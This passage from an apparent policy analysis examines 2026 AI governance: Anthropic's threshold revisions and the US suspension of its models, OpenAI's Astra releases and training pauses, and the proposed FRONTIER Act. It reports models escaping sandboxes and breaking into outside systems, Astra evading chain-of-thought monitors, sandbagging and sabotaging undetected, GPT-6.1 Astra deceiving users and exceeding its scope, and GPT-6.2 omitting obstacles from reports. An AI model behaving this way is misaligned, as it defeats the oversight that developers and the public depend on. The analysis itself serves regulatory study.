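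The decision on chemical and biological weapons was harder to follow, because Anthropic had changed the relevant threshold two weeks earlier. The RSP has two thresholds for these weapons. The first covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In April Anthropic could not tell whether Mythos Preview had crossed this threshold, so it applied filters and access controls, as it had for earlier models with similar abilities.

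The second threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. In April it covered any model that could "significantly help" attackers such as a moderately resourced team with expert support. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold. Experts found the model strong at combining published research but weak at judging which new ideas would work. In one trial, biology PhD graduates used it to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical flaws. Experts consistently produced largely feasible plans.

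Anthropic conceded that a very literal reading of "significantly help" would cover Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make almost any scientist more productive. It planned to revise the wording and did so on May 26. Under the new text, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to making a new weapon. The model would have to enable a well-resourced team to complete the whole process, from design to dissemination, without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

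Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 then stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the second threshold. These statements are consistent under the new wording, because a model can speed up a team's work without substituting for an expert the team lacks, but they would have been much harder to reconcile under the old wording.

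There was a good case for the change, since the old wording covered too much and Anthropic had said in April that it would probably revise it. But the new wording took effect just before the company released a model that arguably fell between the two definitions. The new definition is also hard to test, because an assessor has to judge whether a team would otherwise have needed one of those few hundred people.

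Crossing the threshold would not have stopped the release. Anthropic's policy would instead have required the company to extend its existing protections to more kinds of requests, study the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers.

Under a deployment ban, the wording of the threshold would have made no difference. Anthropic would have had to judge each form of release separately. The main question for Fable 5 would have been how often determined attackers could get past the filters, since the underlying model could give them significant help. For Mythos 5, it would have been whether the partners could be trusted and could keep their access secure. A court could have treated the statement about well-resourced attackers as evidence that the danger would be large without safeguards, and then asked Anthropic to show how much danger remained with them in place.

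### The suspension from June 12 to June 30

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

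The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review. The letter confirmed Just Security's guess that Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* identifies the two provisions he cited. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets it notify a company that a particular export needs a licence.

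Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, the department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but never on this scale. The letter was also an unusual way to control an online service, because Fable 5's customers sent questions to the model and received answers without getting a copy of it. Lawyers disagree about whether a company exports anything when its model replies to someone abroad, and no court had decided this when the department withdrew the order.

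Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain why this was likely. Anthropic understood the concern to be a narrow way of getting past Fable's safeguards, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of this. The two reasons may be connected, since a foreign service that could bypass the safeguards would have some of the help that Anthropic reserved for partners.

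The evidence came from researchers at Amazon, whose cloud business was a Glasswing partner. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, provide an exploit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

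The suspension ended in two stages. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, and extended this permission to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter as saying that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the letter made no such exception for Fable 5. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

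Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter for Fable 5. The company said the filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the few answers it missed were not detailed enough to help an attacker. Blocked requests would go to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to DW, Anthropic had also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government.

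### What the order left unanswered

Lutnick never explained publicly how strong a model's safeguards had to be. In the June 26 letter, quoted by Reddie (2026), he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for the trusted partners, but he did not define "appropriate". Nor is it clear that blocking 99% of attempts should be enough. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is

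1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anthropic could argue that its monitoring should catch someone who tries 100 times and that the answers that get through are too vague to matter. A regulator with a published standard would have to decide whether that argument is good enough. Anthropic also warned that if a single narrow bypass justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

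It is equally unclear what facts persuaded the government to act or to change its mind. The most important was how much the bypass unlocked. The added danger was small if it only helped people find simple flaws, but if it opened up all of the model's hacking capabilities, Fable 5 would have been close to what Anthropic had refused to release in April, a Mythos-class model available to everyone. Anthropic gave its view publicly, but the government published no finding. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that the role of the alleged link to China also remained unclear.

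Anthropic had no obvious independent body to appeal to. The letter applied "until further notice", and the company could apply for licences only from the department that had imposed the restriction. It spent much of June arguing its case to officials in Washington. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security reported speculation that the government had singled the company out for that reason. This suspicion would have been easier to test if the government had published its reasons for the order.

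Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to ask a judge for an injunction and show that keeping Fable 5 available posed an unreasonable risk. Anthropic could have challenged the Amazon report and offered the new filter as a less burdensome precaution. Its comparison with GPT-5.5 might have helped it less, because the bill did not treat information from a rival's frontier model as public. Applying the Hand formula, a judge would have compared the danger during the weeks needed to build the filter with the loss to all of Fable's users, who by Anthropic's count numbered in the hundreds of millions. If the bypass was as narrow as the company claimed, the ban would probably have required the filter but not a complete withdrawal.

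The order also poorly matched the risk that a deployment ban addresses. It barred users by nationality, so under its terms an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a foreign engineer at Anthropic could not. It did restrict internal use, which no state law does, but only for foreign employees, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept using the model for any purpose.

The letter's advantage was that it took the models offline within hours, whereas a court might have needed days or weeks to hear both sides. That delay could have mattered a great deal if the bypass had been universal. Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power, but it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it later drafted its own bill.

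Since the suspension, Anthropic has disclosed more of its standard for blocking cybersecurity requests. It now sorts them into four categories, from clearly dangerous to clearly harmless, and blocks some harmless ones to leave a safety margin. Anthropic can change the margin at its discretion, and its promise to address security risks is too general to determine how wide the margin should be. In September, it released its next model in the same two forms, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

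## OpenAI's Astra models in 2026: one released in restricted form, one held back

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, but limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of testers. At the end of the month it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had found it less honest than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions. That summer and autumn OpenAI also paused training twice, after unreleased models got out of their test environments. As with Anthropic's models, OpenAI was applying its own rules, not a deployment ban.

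### The rule in the Preparedness Framework

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. It covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones.

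OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise its risks. For a model rated Critical, safeguards must also do this during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. OpenAI can therefore still release a Critical model if the remaining risk is low enough. Like the EU Code's test of acceptable risk, OpenAI's test does not consider the benefits of release, and the company decides how much reduction is sufficient.

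OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards and judges whether they are adequate. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, much as Anthropic's earlier policy allowed. OpenAI did not use that argument to explain its decisions on Astra.

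*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out in April 2025 that the framework did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to a Critical model. In 2026, OpenAI had to work out much of that response while developing one. Koessler and colleagues' reason for setting limits in advance applies here, since OpenAI already had a valuable model it wanted to release.

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover training and deployment together. It does not appear to have published a new version by December, and its November releases still used the High and Critical thresholds. It described new procedures in separate posts instead.

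OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 for legal compliance. It applies to models the company has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, for risks from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The company could therefore argue that breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework would not violate California's SB 53. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began before the second document existed and concerned the wording of the Preparedness Framework.

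### What happened before any release

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code that might be dangerous. The models broke out, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models were running without their usual safety guardrails because OpenAI had relied on the sandbox to contain them.

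OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the models were more dangerous in this test than they would have been in public use. Developers have good reason to test models without safeguards, because they need to know what the models can do, but the containment then has to be strong enough to make up for the missing safeguards.

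OpenAI also reported in July that it had paused the internal deployment of a model built to work on long tasks. The risk from that deployment arose outside formal testing, and Anterola and colleagues' near-zero estimate for internal use did not include it.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity more widely. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Nothing disclosed so far comes near critical harm, but a model took the first step towards it by getting into a system it should not reach, before the company had made any decision about release.

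### The August pauses

OpenAI's first response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer.

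Astra had played no part in the break-in, but on August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, without waiting to establish whether the model had crossed the Critical threshold. Eleven days later a significant number of tasks were still paused, and OpenAI was moving safety research into the new secure environments first.

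SB 1047's ban would not have required most of these pauses, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation. The bill's separate security duties would have been more relevant. OpenAI's rule for Critical models covers more of the development process than either state's ban would have, though only OpenAI can enforce it.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Before the incident, it focused on internal deployments and major training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Automated monitors now look for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft and alert staff to likely violations of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

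OpenAI could measure the cost of this precaution fairly well, which is rare in decisions about AI risk. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. If a company spends $1 billion a year on that computing, monitoring costs $200 million a year. Under the Hand formula, monitoring is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of a $1 billion harm by at least 20 percentage points, or of a $100 billion harm by at least 0.2 points. OpenAI had no comparable way to measure how much monitoring lowers the probability of harm.

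### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On September 1, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. A model has Critical cyber capability if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems;
- given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

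Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have learned about those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

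OpenAI saw a danger that someone might misuse these abilities, and a separate danger that the model might act without authorisation. It noted that the second danger exists during internal use as well as after release.

### The evidence that the remaining risk was acceptable

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Most of the evidence compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The main results come from *Path to Astra* and from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release.

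| Question | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| How often did the model refuse forbidden cyber requests when testers tried to get past its safeguards? | 59% | 91.5% |
| How often did it try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very hard assigned task? | 56% of tests | Never |
| How many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour did it trigger in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks? | Baseline | About half as many |
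| How well could monitors detect misconduct from its written reasoning? | Baseline | Less well |

The share of forbidden requests that Astra answered fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. However, Astra is also much better at hacking. If a successful attacker can do more than five times as much damage with Astra as with Sol, the expected harm per attempt has still risen. OpenAI adds other layers, including automated filters, detection of abusive accounts and stricter refusals for high-risk users, so the overall failure rate should be lower than 8.5%. The release decision depended on that overall rate, which a comparison of refusals does not measure.

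The second result addressed what had gone wrong in July. OpenAI gave the models some of the hardest tasks from the same evaluation and planted tempting targets around the tasks. Astra never went after them, even without the usual safeguards. A perfect record in a limited number of tests doesn't rule out rare failures. For example, a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests. A 3% rate could matter a great deal across millions of tasks.

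OpenAI's most worrying finding concerned the monitors, which rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that outside safety experts were concerned about how little of Astra's thinking was visible.

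OpenAI replied that Astra had evaded the monitors mainly when told to, and that in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. These results are relevant to how likely Astra is to misbehave, but a model that can hide misconduct can also make such tests less reliable. The company accepted that it needed ways to check alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

OpenAI used outside testers to look for ways past Astra's safeguards, but it made the comparisons in the table itself. In a case under a deployment ban, these comparisons would have helped OpenAI show that it had taken care, because it had delayed parts of the work, strengthened several safeguards and published unfavourable results. They would have been weaker evidence that the remaining risk was reasonable. To judge that, a court would have needed some idea of how often determined attackers could get past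 all the safeguards together, and what they could then do.

### What the restriction covered

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. It went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers were to get access within days, according to terms quoted by Willison (2026). The restriction was therefore on what the model would do rather than on who could use it. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model helped with defensive work, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but that its safeguards blocked requests to create exploits.

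At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through Daybreak, its programme for approved security users. It warned that the safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. This is still much less of a burden than withholding the whole model, as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview.

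In November, OpenAI gave a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit software flaws and also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, its maker, classed as highly severe. The model had also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

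OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. The case for a restricted release is as strong here as it was for Mythos Preview, but it depends on how well OpenAI vets its customers. The company planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers in the programme's top tier.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In an interview reported by the *Wall Street Journal* and quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, because it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned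 to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

After the cancellation, OpenAI still hoped to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and build later versions of GPT-6 from it. SB 1047 would have allowed this, but under the EU's Code OpenAI must also find the risk of continued development acceptable. It could reasonably do so if the faults came from the last stage of training and the model stayed in a secure environment while OpenAI corrected them.

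The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to give up a planned release, but it is a limited test of the company's restraint. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described it as a normal product decision about a model that would not have been good for users. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back. It also had GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old, to sell. It would be harder to hold back a model that customers loved but that posed a small risk of catastrophe to everyone else.

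The standard that GPT-6.1 missed is also hard to identify from outside. OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within scope and telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI therefore accepted some loss of candour in GPT-6.2 but not the loss in GPT-6.1. It may have had a sound reason, such as the size of the regression, but a regulator would need a stated limit to check it.

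### Safety cases before training

OpenAI was dealing with another escape while it was deciding not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error and reached a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models involved.

On September 29 the company published proposed practices for frontier training, built around the safety case, the kind of structured argument used in nuclear power. A developer would have to make one before starting a training run, and it would rest on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main steps:

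- check the training tasks, by hand as well as with AI agents, so that a model does not earn rewards for cheating;
- track whether the model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further work;
- have strong models attack the sandbox, then close the gaps they find;
- keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter afterwards;
- monitor the run live, with a system that can pause it automatically before harm occurs.

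A safety case of this kind would come before the judgement a deployment ban requires, and could prevent incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where the harm occurred during a test. The developer would also have to state which safeguards it was relying on, so others could look for the weakest part of the argument.

OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that developers have not seen before. Its proposal covered only the reinforcement learning stage, not internal use or release. It described what a developer should do but gave no one outside the company the power to reject a weak safety case.

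### Back to training, without the internet

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, after an 11-day pause. It had first cut the training environments off from the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to September 2, but September 20 fits an 11-day pause better if OpenAI stopped work promptly.

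| What OpenAI paused | What prompted it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face incident | Work resumed case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | The incident and the need for stronger safeguards | Resumed after two weeks |
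| Internal work with Astra that fell short of new security requirements | The August 7 finding on cyber capability | Some continued under the new controls; much was still paused on August 18 |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Concern about containment and alignment in more capable models | Restarted on August 28 |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | The September escape | Reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on October 1 |

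OpenAI used teams of AI agents to search its research environment for weaknesses. Business Standard reports that the agents found flaws in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, and some found ways to communicate with agents they should not have been able to contact. OpenAI fixed the flaws and stressed that it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. Two outside AI safety evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, which they announced in late October, three weeks after training had resumed.

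After these searches, OpenAI knew much more about its weaknesses than it had in July and had fixed many of them. But outsiders kept finding problems the company had missed, which is a reason to allow a wide safety margin for problems still undiscovered. Cutting off internet access provides that margin better than fixing known flaws one at a time. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the restriction will stay until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI has not specified what safeguards would be enough.

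By November the company had also added a check before internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may take part in the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The review before internal deployment closes part of the gap left by laws that regulate only release, because a model has to pass it before OpenAI's staff can use the model for practical work, even if the company never releases it.

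GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released that reached High capability for AI self-improvement, equivalent to giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted, this rating requires security controls but, unlike the cyber rating, no particular safeguards against misaligned behaviour in internal use. OpenAI added monitoring and alignment checks anyway. The same system card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI was therefore relying more on the model for research while one of its ways of checking the model was becoming weaker.

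On December 1, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed extending the approach to the whole industry. Under their plan, described in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), every company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models crossed an agreed capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models effectively, which had been getting harder with Astra. OpenAI cited its own pause as evidence that shared standards were needed, since it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories were taking similar care.

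The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next words in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower figure means better prediction. Developers can conveniently calculate perplexity during training, before a model has learned to do particular jobs. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also came from its own private code, so outsiders could not verify them. Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

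## Federal bills that would let the US government stop a model

In 2026 members of Congress from both parties proposed ways for the federal government to stop a dangerous frontier model. The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, the same week that OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Under the bill, licensed experts would judge whether the largest developers' models do more good than harm, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model in an emergency. A draft by Anthropic would leave the emergency decision to a judge. A group of senators has also discussed a general duty of care. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

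### Weighing a model's benefits against its risk

The standard in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if its safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In the notation of the Hand formula, a model passes if

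anticipated benefits > P × L

The bill's test compares total benefits with total expected harm, whereas the Hand formula tests each precaution separately, so the two can give different results. In the earlier example with invented numbers, publishing a model's weights was unreasonable under the Hand formula because filtered access was much safer. Publishing them would still pass the bill's test, because the $600 million in yearly benefits exceeds the $500 million in expected harm and the bill's definition doesn't require a comparison with safer forms of release. A strict assessor could read "adequate to ensure" as requiring a margin for uncertainty, but the developer would have no duty to take further precautions once the benefits exceeded the expected harm by that margin.

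The test also counts every benefit, including small conveniences, but only catastrophic harms, which the bill defines almost as SB 53 does. If a model helped criminals commit billions of dollars of small frauds, those frauds would not count against it. The EU's Code has the opposite bias, since its acceptance test leaves out benefits.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is broader than SB 53's in one respect, because it adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone build or release. It could therefore cover a gang that directs a model step by step in an attack on a power grid. But the help must be "not publicly available". Unlike the bill's separate exclusion for public information, this phrase does not rule out comparison with other AI models, so a developer could argue that its model adds no catastrophic risk because a rival's public model gives the same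 help.

### Licensed verifiers

Each "very large" developer must hire an independent verification organisation, or verifier, to assess it continually, but a model does not have to pass the test before release. A developer is very large if it has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. A start-up that had spent $15 billion but earned only $1 billion would therefore not need a verifier, however capable its model. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the Secretary would appoint, could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

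The Under Secretary would also license the verifiers. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it will use. Once hired, the verifier can see unredacted records and systems and talk to staff. It reports at least every six months, to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, and recommends corrections if the developer's framework, monitoring or safeguards fall short of the standard. If new information undermines an earlier favourable report, the verifier has seven days to send a supplement.

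Developers choose their own verifiers, which gives a verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to offset this by revoking a verifier's licence if a model it has verified turns out to fail the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't carry out. Verifiers face little other pressure, because nobody can sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might take the work without this immunity, given how large the damages could be, but it also means that an honest but careless verifier would lose only its business.

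### What happens when a model fails the test

Failing the standard is not itself an offence under the bill. Suppose a verifier reports on March 1 that a developer's filter is too weak, that the model's benefits no longer outweigh its risk, and that the developer should install a better filter. The developer has until March 15 to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do. The verifier then has a week to give its opinion on whether that is enough. By March 31, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the opinion attached, and publish a redacted copy of the verifier's report.

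If the developer answers that it will keep the old filter, it has done what the section expressly requires, even if the verifier calls this inadequate. The developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, refusing access, missing a report or misrepresenting what it has done. The section does not penalize running a model that fails the test or rejecting the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary may order a further assessment, but that would only produce another report. The main consequences are publicity and the possibility that a court might use the report in a later negligence case.

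The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation. The bill directs this official to set minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks, and large developers must comply with their own frameworks or face court orders and fines of up to $1 million a day. The Under Secretary could therefore try to require every framework to include a promise not to release or use a model that fails the benefit test, which would come close to a federal deployment ban. A developer would reply that Congress made the standard something for verifiers to report on and gave no official the power to turn it into a prohibition. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* supports the developer's argument by describing the rulemaking power as "narrow".

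Even without such a regulation, the bill would enforce frameworks more firmly than the state laws do. The developer that promised a 1% limit on filter failures and released its model at 4% would owe up to $30 million after 30 days, and a judge could order it to comply. As under the state laws, the developer could loosen its limit the day before release, unless the minimum requirements prevented that.

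### Internal use and incidents in testing

The bill covers internal use more fully than any state law now does. A developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. The three states require this only for extensive internal use. Large developers must send the Under Secretary regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and verifiers must apply the benefit test to that use. An emergency order can suspend internal use or halt development, so it could stop a dangerous test even if the test was a reasonable evaluation, which SB 1047's ban would have allowed.

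Developers would have to report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, cited OpenAI's escaped models as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill does not define loss of control, but it would be hard to read the term as excluding a model that leaves its sandbox and breaks into another company's systems.

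The government would struggle to follow up on such a report because the bill gives the Under Secretary no subpoena power and does not protect employees who come forward. If a developer is too small to need a verifier, the Secretary might have to decide whether to issue an emergency order based on little more than what the developer chose to disclose.

### How an emergency order works

Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the Secretary finds that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order can apply to a frontier developer of any size. It can cover everything the developer does with the model, or only certain users, purposes or ways of getting access. It can also make use of the model conditional on safeguards, for example by allowing public access only with a particular filter in place. Unless the order provides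 otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

The Secretary normally starts with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, and can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in effect. The Secretary should first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step by explaining in writing why the risk leaves no time for it. Every order must describe the source of the risk, what would end the order, and any correction that would solve the problem.

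A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. No assessment is required otherwise, which gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods.

The developer can ask for a hearing inside the Commerce Department, where it can see all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence supports the order", a phrase the bill does not define. The Secretary also makes the final decision. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may set the order aside if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Under this kind of review, judges mainly check that an official followed the law and reasoned sensibly from the evidence, and don't decide for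 themselves whether the model is dangerous.

### One order from start to finish

The following timeline is invented, but its time limits come from the bill. In it, the law is fully in effect in 2028, the developer is large enough to need a verifier, and the Secretary decides there is no time to give notice.

| Date in 2028 | What happens | Time limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | The verifier concludes that a public model fails the standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The verifier has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary |
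| May 4 | The verifier refers the matter | The Secretary has no deadline and no duty to issue an order |
| May 8 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, and the developer takes the model offline | The order lapses after 45 days at most, on June 22 |
| May 11 | The Secretary sends the order to four congressional committees | Three days after the order |
| May 18 | The developer applies for a hearing | Ten days after the order |
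| June 17 | The Secretary rejects the developer's arguments | 30 days after the application |
| June 20 | The Secretary issues a final order | Before the provisional order lapses |
| June 21 | The developer sues | The court has ten days to set a schedule, and the order normally stays in force meanwhile |
| September 15 | The Secretary renews the order after making a new finding | Before the final order lapses, 90 days after June 20 |

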